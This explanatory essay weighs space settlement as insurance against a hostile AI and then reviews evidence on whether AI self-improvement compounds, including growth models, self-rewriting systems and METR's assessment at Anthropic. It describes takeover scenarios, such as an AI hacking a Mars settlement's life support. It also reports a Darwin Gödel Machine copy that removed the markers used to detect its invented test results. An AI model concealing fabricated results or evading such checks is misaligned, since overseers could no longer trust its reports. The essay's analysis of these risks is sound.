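If nobody can be sure of preventing a hostile AI, people could at least try to live in more than one place. Supporters of space settlement see it as insurance, because one disaster could kill everyone while all people live on Earth. A self-sufficient community on Mars could survive that disaster and might eventually resettle Earth. This argument works well for several kinds of disaster, but AI is a harder case because a hostile AI might follow people to Mars.

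### Mars as life insurance

The best-known supporter of this view is Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 to send people to Mars. His 2017 paper *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* describes two paths for humanity. People can stay on Earth until some event wipes them out, or spread to other planets. Musk said he had no immediate doomsday in mind, but thought history suggested that one would come eventually.

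Musk also told an interviewer, according to Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*, that Mars provides no insurance if its inhabitants would die once supply ships from Earth stopped coming. A crewed mission depends on supplies from Earth, so it provides no insurance. Only a self-sufficient settlement, one that could survive and grow without those supplies, would provide it. Such a settlement would have to make its own pumps, medicines and computer chips, and nobody knows how many people that would take.

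The Economist once dismissed Musk's fear of extinction because wars and diseases may kill billions of people but not everyone. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the brain emulation roadmap, defended Musk in the Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*. He agreed that natural disasters are unlikely to end humanity. The average mammal species lasts about a million years, and people are unusually numerous, widespread and adaptable, so he put the natural risk at no more than about one in a million per year. But he considered human-made dangers much more likely, and new ones keep appearing, such as nuclear weapons and designer pathogens, which nobody had a century ago. Even a disaster that spared some people could leave them much more vulnerable to the next one.

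Sandberg estimated that a second world with the same annual risk as Earth would at least halve the total risk to humanity. If disasters on the two worlds are independent, the benefit is much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each world has a 10 per cent chance per century of a disaster that destroys only that world, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys every world at once.

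| Number of worlds | Chance that local disasters destroy them all | Total chance of extinction, including shared disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | practically zero | 5.0% |

Settling a second world removes more than half of the total risk, but settling eight more removes only about one further percentage point. The remaining risk comes from the shared disasters, which extra worlds do not prevent. The value of settlement therefore depends on which disasters stay on one planet.

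The argument for settling space is strongest for asteroid impacts, because an asteroid that hits Earth can't harm anyone on Mars. It is also strong for pandemics, because a journey of several months works as a quarantine. It holds for nuclear war if the countries involved have no weapons that can reach Mars and no enemies living there. Sandberg adds that a refuge may protect people from dangers nobody has thought of yet, whereas most other precautions deal with only one danger.

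In *Security Among The Stars*, Lankhof (2022) went through the widely accepted existential risks one by one and similarly concluded that settling space would immediately reduce the danger from some, such as supervolcanoes, but would leave the danger from rogue AI unchanged.

### What Hassabis told Musk

Musk may not have counted AI among the dangers to humanity until 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited his rocket factory. The fullest account is in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk. In the factory canteen, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because superintelligent machines might decide to get rid of people. Musk was silent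 for almost a minute. He concluded that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

Isaacson's account is the best available because it quotes Hassabis directly about the visit, but it omits the remark that made the conversation famous, that AI could follow people to Mars. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair version, Musk himself described Mars as a bolt-hole in case AI turned on humanity, and an amused Hassabis replied that the AI would follow. Gizmodo relays a New York Times version in which Hassabis said Musk's plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too.

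In a 2025 interview excerpted in New Savanna (2025), the investor Peter Thiel told the story as a contest in which Musk and Hassabis each claimed to be working on the most important project in the world, until Hassabis mentioned that his AI could follow Musk to Mars. Thiel offered this only as a rough version, and accounts differ on who first connected AI with Mars, so the exact wording is unreliable.

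Thiel also claimed that Musk did not grasp the point until 2024. UnHerd (2025) reports Thiel's view that in that year Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project, a place to build a new society. Musk's statements don't fit this very well. In 2023 he told Isaacson that getting to Mars had become "far more pressing" with AI on the way, and that he was also starting an AI company because he needed to focus on making AI safe. In 2025 he still described Mars as life insurance.

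Mironov (2026) reported for the Russian news site Vesti that Musk had proposed storing archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Musk listed loss of control over AI among the threats that might make them necessary. An archive could help survivors rebuild after a war, but it would be useless if a hostile AI killed everyone.

### Why AI might reach every planet

Toby Ord makes Hassabis's point more generally in *The Precipice*. He thinks disease, war and tyranny on one planet would make the same disasters somewhat more likely on others. But he calls unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, "almost completely correlated" across planets, so if it destroys people on one, it will probably destroy them on all. His other example of such a risk is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to the speed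 of light and destroy everything it reached.

A hostile AI with the drives that Omohundro described would have reasons to pursue people who settled on Mars, so distance might not protect them as it would from an earthquake. Mars contains useful materials, and settlers with advanced technology might build a rival AI. Even an AI whose goals concerned only something on Earth might have reason to remove anyone who could later interfere.

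An AI on Earth might not need a spacecraft to attack a settlement on Mars. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the AI could try to break into the settlement's computers almost at once. The settlers would depend on machines for breathable air, and an AI that controlled those machines could kill everyone there.

On Ord's figures, if space settlements eliminated every other existential risk but did nothing about AI, the total risk over the next hundred years would fall only from about 17 per cent to about 10 per cent.

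A danger that settlement can't reduce also limits how long humanity can expect to survive. In work separate from his critique of the intelligence explosion, Thorstad argues that high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, because people who escape one danger will probably soon meet another. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the average only to five.

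The gain would be much larger if the present were a "time of perils", after which risk fell permanently. Some people hope that settling space would cause that fall. If settlement reduced the risk from 20 to 5 per cent per century, humanity could expect to survive 19 more centuries. But if the remaining 5 per cent came from AI that could reach every world, more settlements would add almost nothing to that expected survival time.

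### Senders, receivers and spacecraft

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Ord's claim about AI. Ord is probably right about vacuum collapse, but an AI that spreads as information needs a receiver as well as a sender. Most settlements would presumably stay in touch with each other. But some people might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and refuse all contact. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive this way for humanity to have a long future.

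The post concedes that some signals would get through. Twentieth-century dictatorships banned foreign broadcasts, but some citizens heard them anyway, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tempting people to listen. The post suggests that some settlements would have their own superintelligence to block communication. Others might give up modern technology or lose it in a catastrophe.

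Refusing to listen to an AI would not protect a space colony if the AI could launch its own craft. One commenter pointed out that an automated probe is much easier to send than a human colony, since it needs no air or food. The post's author replied that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers. Defenders might also see the probe coming and prepare, and most scholars who compare attack with defence in war think defence usually has the advantage.

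Another commenter thought distance would help very little. Settlements would be more fragile than communities on Earth, and even present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. The commenter compared a remote settlement to North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants reject contact with outsiders. An AI that wanted all available matter for computers would have a reason to go to the island, and it could go to Pluto for the same reason.

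The commenter's argument is stronger for a superintelligence that has taken over Earth. Most evidence about attack and defence comes from wars between human armies, but this war would be between a few thousand settlers and an opponent that controls a planet's factories. Some hostile AIs might still leave settlers alone. An AI might care only about Earth, or value the near future so much more than the distant future that it never attacked Mars. A less capable AI might be good enough at biology to design a deadly virus but fail in its attack on Mars, or break itself with a bad self-modification. Such incompetence seems less likely, though, after many rounds of successful self-improvement.

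Settlers would also have trouble defending themselves. Without advanced technology, they couldn't detect a probe, and on Mars they would soon run out of breathable air. If they relied on a superintelligence to guard them, they would have to give it safe goals, which is the problem they left Earth to escape.

Having many settlements doesn't solve the problem if an AI could pursue people in all of them. If ten isolated settlements each have an independent 20 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 89 per cent. But suppose there is also an 80 per cent chance that the AI pursues people everywhere and succeeds. Even if the 89 per cent figure holds in the remaining cases, the overall chance that anyone survives is only about 18 per cent.

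### Whether settlement would add new dangers

Each independent world would also be another place where someone might build a hostile AI. Suppose each world has a 2 per cent chance per century of building an AI that could destroy all the other worlds. With ten worlds, the chance that at least one does so in a century is about 18 per cent. This assumes that every world has its own AI industry. If some of Earth's researchers moved to Mars, the total risk might not change much, because it depends more on how many people are building AI than on where they live.

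But distance would make agreements harder to enforce. Inspectors would need months to reach Mars, and a secret project might finish before they arrived. In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, each player must trust the others to hold back, and trust is harder to maintain among many players who can't easily check on one another.

Dangerous technology would be harder to control if people settled other star systems. One commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* notes that messages between distant colonies could take thousands of years, so no central government could supervise them. People could stay in the solar system until someone found a better way to govern, or they could put an AI in every colony to detect and destroy dangerous technology. The commenter admits that the second option could become a tyranny.

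The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile P. Torres expect settlement to lead to wars between worlds. In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, Deudney points out that technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. He compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He also thinks that energy beams might one day cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, though he accepts that the outer solar system is too far away.

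Torres argued in a 2018 paper that settlers would adapt to their different worlds and gradually diverge in their bodies, minds and values. In Torres's view, no government could police worlds so far apart, and the settlers on each would have a reason to strike first because they would fear a first strike by the others. Torres concluded that people should delay colonizing space for as long as possible.

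The critique of Thorstad replies that distance removes reasons for war as well as opportunities for it. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other, presumably because they have almost nothing to do with each other. Geographical barriers such as the Amazon may also help explain why South American countries have fought so few wars. But a settlement remote enough to avoid all quarrels would also struggle to send help. Lankhof notes a similar trade-off between security and prosperity, because a settlement that avoids depending on others gives up some of the benefits of trade.

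The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in a 2019 paper, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accepted that vast future suffering deserves attention in any discussion of life in space, but found Torres's picture of a war of all against all flawed and unpersuasive. He saw a real danger that people would take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

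Ćirković is right that people can't stay on Earth forever, since the planet will become uninhabitable in about a billion years. But taking an extra thousand years to be careful would use only about a millionth of that time. The stronger reason to hurry is that a disaster confined to Earth could end humanity during the wait. How strong that reason is depends on whether people could survive the disaster somewhere on Earth.

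Torres's and Deudney's arguments don't depend on AI, but AI could make the conflicts worse. If two worlds feared a sudden attack from each other, each would have a reason to let AI control its weapons, and perhaps to build a more powerful AI first. Settling space could then make an AI disaster more likely.

### Refuges on Earth

Almost any disaster would leave Earth more hospitable than Mars. Even after the impact that killed the large dinosaurs, Earth still had air, water and many living animals. A bunker on Earth is therefore an obvious alternative to a Mars settlement. In the Uehiro Centre post, Sandberg thought refuges on Earth would cost little by comparison, though he noted that people dispute how effective they would be. He concluded that space refuges were not crazy but might not be the best use of the money.

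Nobody has a reliable cost estimate for a self-sufficient settlement, but earlier projects give some idea. The International Space Station has cost more than $100 billion, usually houses about seven people and depends on supplies from Earth. Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in the Arizona desert, cost roughly $150 million. Eight people lived in it from 1991 to 1993, but its oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. A Mars settlement would have to solve the same problem without breathable air outside.

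Antarctica has air, water and fairly regular deliveries, yet none of its stations could support itself. A commenter on Sandberg's post took this as a sign that self-sufficient space settlements are nowhere near feasible. In reply to a similar objection, Sandberg said that work on such settlements could benefit Earth anyway, because enclosed habitats developed for Mars would also make excellent refuges here.

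Supporters of settlement have some good replies. A commenter on *Security Among The Stars* argues that bunkers are hard to keep isolated. A single resident who leaves a vent open or orders food could let in a disease, and the mistake might go unnoticed until much later. On Mars, isolation is automatic and mistakes show up quickly. The same commenter thinks a settlement could be useful before it is fully self-sufficient, if it could outlast a pandemic on Earth and make a couple of trips back.

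Lankhof adds that hardly anyone is building refuges to save humanity, whereas several groups are already trying to settle space. He expects people to go for reasons such as curiosity, profit and national pride. If settlements are built anyway for those reasons, someone would only need to pay extra to make them more resilient, which would be much easier to justify than paying for a settlement purely as insurance.

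The comparison looks different for AI, because what matters most is what the AI wants.

| Disaster | People in a refuge on Earth | People in a self-sufficient settlement on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Likely to survive all but the largest, with enough stored food | Unharmed |
| Engineered pandemic | Survive if nobody lets the disease in | Likely to survive, because travel takes months |
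| Nuclear war | May survive in a deep or remote refuge | Survive unless someone attacks Mars too |
| Hostile AI that ignores isolated people | May survive | May survive |
| Hostile AI that wants only Earth | Probably die | May survive |
| Hostile AI that wants all the resources it can reach | Die | Probably die later |

Mars is therefore clearly better than a bunker as protection from AI only if the AI would destroy every refuge on Earth and then stop. Nobody has shown that this is likely. In the last case, Mars offers extra time, which would help only if the settlers could use it to build a defence or move farther away. They would also have to be living on Mars before the AI existed, and the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI is advancing much faster than the ability to live on other planets.

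## Does AI self-improvement compound? The evidence so far

How much time people have to take any precaution depends largely on whether AI self-improvement compounds, meaning that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. AI already helps people build better AI, but that alone doesn't settle the question. Hanson argued that bursts of tools improving other tools usually run out. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also treats AI as one positive feedback loop among many, and begins with the question of when such loops accelerate.

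### A simple growth model

Take a software-only singularity, in which AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Call the efficiency of their software A, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, and call the total amount of research done so far R. The simplest model assumes that

A is proportional to R^r

The exponent r (unrelated to the *r* in Conitzer's game) measures the returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7.

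To double A, the AIs must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each further doubling multiplies R by the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before. But twice as many AI researchers now share the work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

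| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for a thousandfold gain | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years | Infinite efficiency after 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years | Infinite efficiency after about 9 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years | Growth keeps slowing |

At r = 2, the series 12 + 8.5 + 6 + … never exceeds about 41 months, however many doublings it includes. The returns must shrink before then, and the model doesn't predict when. It does quantify the premise that Chalmers found missing from Good's argument. In the model, crossing r = 1 is also less dramatic than it sounds, since a thousandfold gain takes ten years at r = 1 and six at r = 1.2.

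### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect the figures needed for this calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and the figures vary widely. One estimate is that the computing power needed for a given result in pretraining, the main stage of training, falls to a third each year. Another, which covers all the methods that go into a model, is that it falls to a tenth. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- or threefold a year, and the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold.

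If total research effort tripled each year, r would be 1 on the first estimate of software progress and about 2.1 on the second. A third estimate, of only 1.5-fold progress a year in small models, would put r below 0.4. The available data are therefore consistent with anything from a rapid intelligence explosion to a gradual slowdown.

The research group Epoch AI studied narrower kinds of software with better records, and estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and roughly 1.4 for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on such work in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and concluded that feedback from automated research could outweigh diminishing returns.

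Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate how far such an explosion would go. They start from an AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their central value of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. They call this an intermediate view and admit that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results.

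### Whether scarce computing power breaks the loop

The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, even though they must test their ideas on the same number of computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

Economists often represent such a shortage by giving each input a weight. If labour has weight s and computing power has weight 1 − s, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by a factor of 2^s, not 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. The table keeps r at 2 and the first doubling at 12 months.

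| Weight of labour | Next two doublings (months) | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (computers don't matter) | 8.5, 6 | Infinite efficiency after 41 months |
| 0.55 | 11.6, 11.2 | Infinite efficiency after 29 years |
| 1/3 | 13.5, 15.1 | Growth keeps slowing |

A change in this weight can therefore turn an explosion into a slowdown even if r stays the same. The weight of one-third comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the forum's automatic summary, the post uses growth rates of 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software efficiency. The weighted average for computing power and labour gives a growth rate of 1.15 for research effort, so r is about 0.96 (1.1 divided by 1.15). Multiplying r by the weight of labour gives an effective return of about 0.32, far too low for acceleration.

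Eth and Davidson had already answered this in the summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where they write that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If every doubling of A also halves the compute an experiment needs, a fixed stock of computers can run twice as many experiments and no longer weakens the feedback loop.

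It isn't clear that the computing power needed for useful experiments falls in this way. Some ideas work in small models but not in large ones, so researchers may have to test them at close to full size, which keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster at the largest scales than at small ones, which suggests that past software progress depended partly on having more computers. They also report that the one attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive, so the data don't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the feedback loop.

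### Systems that rewrite code

Researchers can also look for compounding by building a small self-improving system and seeing whether it speeds up. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, finds the same cycle in all the recent systems of this kind. The system proposes a change, tries it, checks the result, keeps the change if it worked, and starts the next round from there. People still choose the goal, the test and the budget.

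AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses this cycle to improve algorithms. A person supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. Language models suggest edits, and the system runs and scores each edited program and stores the best ones in a database. The models draw on these programs for their next edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power.

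AlphaEvolve also found a way to speed up by 23 per cent an important calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AI did speed up its own development here, but a 1 per cent gain does almost nothing to bring the next gain sooner.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in the same year by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces proof with trial and error. It starts with a simple programming agent, a language model with tools and instructions. The agent reads its own code, suggests a change and produces a modified copy. Copies that can still program go into an archive, and later rounds may start from any of them, including ones that looked mediocre at first. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing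 real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

The agent that makes the changes is itself a programming agent, so getting better at programming should make it better at changing itself. The researchers tested this by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version ended up with a lower score. This is decent evidence of compounding on a small scale, but the language model inside the agent, which supplied most of its ability, never changed. One copy also repeated Eurisko's trick. When told to stop inventing the results of tests it hadn't run, it removed the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

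AIDE² is a newer system from the start-up Weco. In July 2026 Weco reported that one agent had spent eight days rewriting another's code, and that the result beat a version human engineers had tuned for two years. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that the run produced seven successive improvements without supervision, that these also helped on tasks the system had not seen, and that the system cheated less often as it went on. But Weco did not show that the improved agent was any better at improving agents, which would count as compounding, and it claims only the lowest of three levels of self-improvement.

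All these systems leave the underlying model unchanged, whereas A-Evolve-Training tries to improve one. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the system spent four rounds testing ways to train a language model with 30 billion parameters, using the results of each round to plan the next. The model's scores rose modestly. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs producing better and better AIs by themselves was "nonsense". He said that programs have refined themselves for decades, and that real recursion would also require an AI to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His point about hardware goes too far, since a software loop could improve a system considerably on existing chips, but his point about testing is harder to dismiss.

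AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on problems where a computer can score an answer in minutes. Most questions in AI research take longer to test and are less clearly defined. According to 虎嗅网, most agents in a test called AI4AI-Bench adjusted what surrounds a learning algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Wen (2026) surveys the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Several start-ups, including Recursive, now make self-improvement their main business, but this shows only that investors think it might work.

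### What the developers report about themselves

The large AI companies run a much bigger version of the loop, in which thousands of employees and AI agents build the next model together. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies.

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the real gain. Kwa (2026) notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job, but argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that researchers more than doubled their output. Some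 of his colleagues disagree, and the new code may well not be as good or as concise, because AI can produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude leads. The blogger therandomarchivist's *2027* reports that this estimate rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, when about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work in August for every day of human work. Neither company's figures measure the value of the work. OpenAI's, for example, count the days an agent spends on a failed experiment.

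OpenAI's own test, the RSI Index, covers tasks such as debugging research systems and speeding up training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent in July, against 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. 虎嗅网 warns that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or the formula that combines them, so the score should not be read as the percentage of a goal completed. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first of its released models to get that rating. In one set of short experiments on a single chip, therandomarchivist reports, Astra reduced the time needed to train a small language model by an average of 43 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a sister model.

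All these measures rose quickly during 2026, probably for a reason, but they measure activity or skill rather than faster progress. Staff surveys have a similar problem. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on one, saying that it had too few respondents and that METR's own research had shown how badly people judge their productivity with AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, mentions a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers in which one thought the new model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain that model's sudden jump in ability.

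Outside tests have been less favorable. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the rejections fit a common complaint that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging which research is worth doing. In September the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

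### METR at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

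METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, that number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

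Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gives 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the data from public models alone could be explained as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make that explanation harder to maintain. Earlier estimates had also been lower, with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

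METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it, but thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. On these figures, AI alone would have increased the speed of progress by a factor of about 1.7. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If these figures are right, the company as a whole gained far less than its employees thought they had gained individually.

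Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. Researchers who work faster also need more experiments, so Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for research as AI made its staff more productive. He borrows a formula for progress from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research computing a weight of 0.45. If both inputs rise together, labour produces only 55 per cent of the gain, even if AI supplies all the extra labour. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

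This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because computers that run experiments are a separate expense. But it affects whether the loop could keep going by itself. If Anthropic needed many more chips to go twice as fast, AI would have achieved less on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research computing would slow AI down more effectively than one would expect from METR's figures.

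METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, saying that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the cuts on the grounds that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but readers now can't check METR's reasoning on the part of the report that matters most for compounding.

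Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

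### A faster pace or a rising one

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, self-improvement may not be compounding. Suppose a company gives every employee an excellent programming tool and progress becomes twice as fast. If the pace then stays the same, the gain was one-time. With compounding, progress would later become three times as fast as it was originally, then five times, without any growth in staff or computers. METR compared one period with another, which can't easily distinguish a one-time gain from the start of compounding.

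Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with a constant number of people and computers. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must be greater than 1: r, how strongly research effort responds when AI becomes more capable, and how strongly capability responds when software becomes more efficient. Cunningham works at METR, so his paper and METR's report are not entirely independent.

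By one estimate, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since programming agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, these figures imply that research gets about four times as hard while AI makes researchers only about 2.4 times as productive, so hiring and new computers have to make up the difference.

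The authors made that estimate in September, called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and thought the 9 per cent figure had been rising lately. METR's interviews also suggest a rise. Anthropic's employees reported about twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model that they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled, the increase would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the two models were less than about five points apart on the index. At nine points apart, it would fall well short. But the employees were estimating their own productivity, and the gap between 12 times and 1.7 times shows that such estimates may be a poor guide to the company's progress.

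An acceleration might also be real but short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. If a program for a routine calculation already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Progress would then depend on the parts AI is bad at improving, such as the basic design of a network, where a single test can take weeks.

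Self-improvement could also be narrow. AI might keep getting better at writing fast code and raising test scores, because a computer can check both, but improve little at medicine or management. This would fit METR's data, because METR measured well-defined tasks. Such an AI would be much less alarming than Good's ultraintelligent machine, though one that was superhuman only at programming could still break into many computers.

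The calculation also leaves out the revenue that more capable AI brings in, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, slower loop. It would not help a seed AI that took off overnight, but it could keep progress accelerating for years even if the software loop never becomes self-sustaining. Tadepalli's extra chips are an example, and they weaken the case for a sudden takeoff more than the case for a fast one.

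### Forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters have brought their dates forward in response to this evidence. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

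Others expect it sooner. therandomarchivist reports that in October Clark moved his favored forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. He had doubted that AI would learn which experiments are worth running, but a new test of that skill, TasteVal, eased his doubt. The test's results depend heavily on the scoring method. By one measure, AI's performance recently doubled about every three months, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in a year. By a stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget, it doubled every 14.6 months.

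The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, updated its estimates on 10 November. All six of its researchers now thought that an AI better than any human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. One extrapolation, which assumed that the recent pace would continue, gave a 65 per cent chance of this by the end of that year. METR's report was the main reason for the change, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's findings. The forecast would also be premature if the speed-up at Anthropic turned out to be a one-time gain.

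These forecasts cover only the automation of research. A company could automate all its research in 2027 and still see progress level off if r is low or computing power is scarce. Davidson and Houlden's central case falls between that outcome and an overnight takeoff.

### What measurement would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that the companies already have and could publish without revealing much. The most useful would be how fast software efficiency has grown since 2024, how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Nobody outside the companies has data on how much computing power goes into running these AI systems. With these figures, outsiders could calculate r for each company and track whether it rises or falls.

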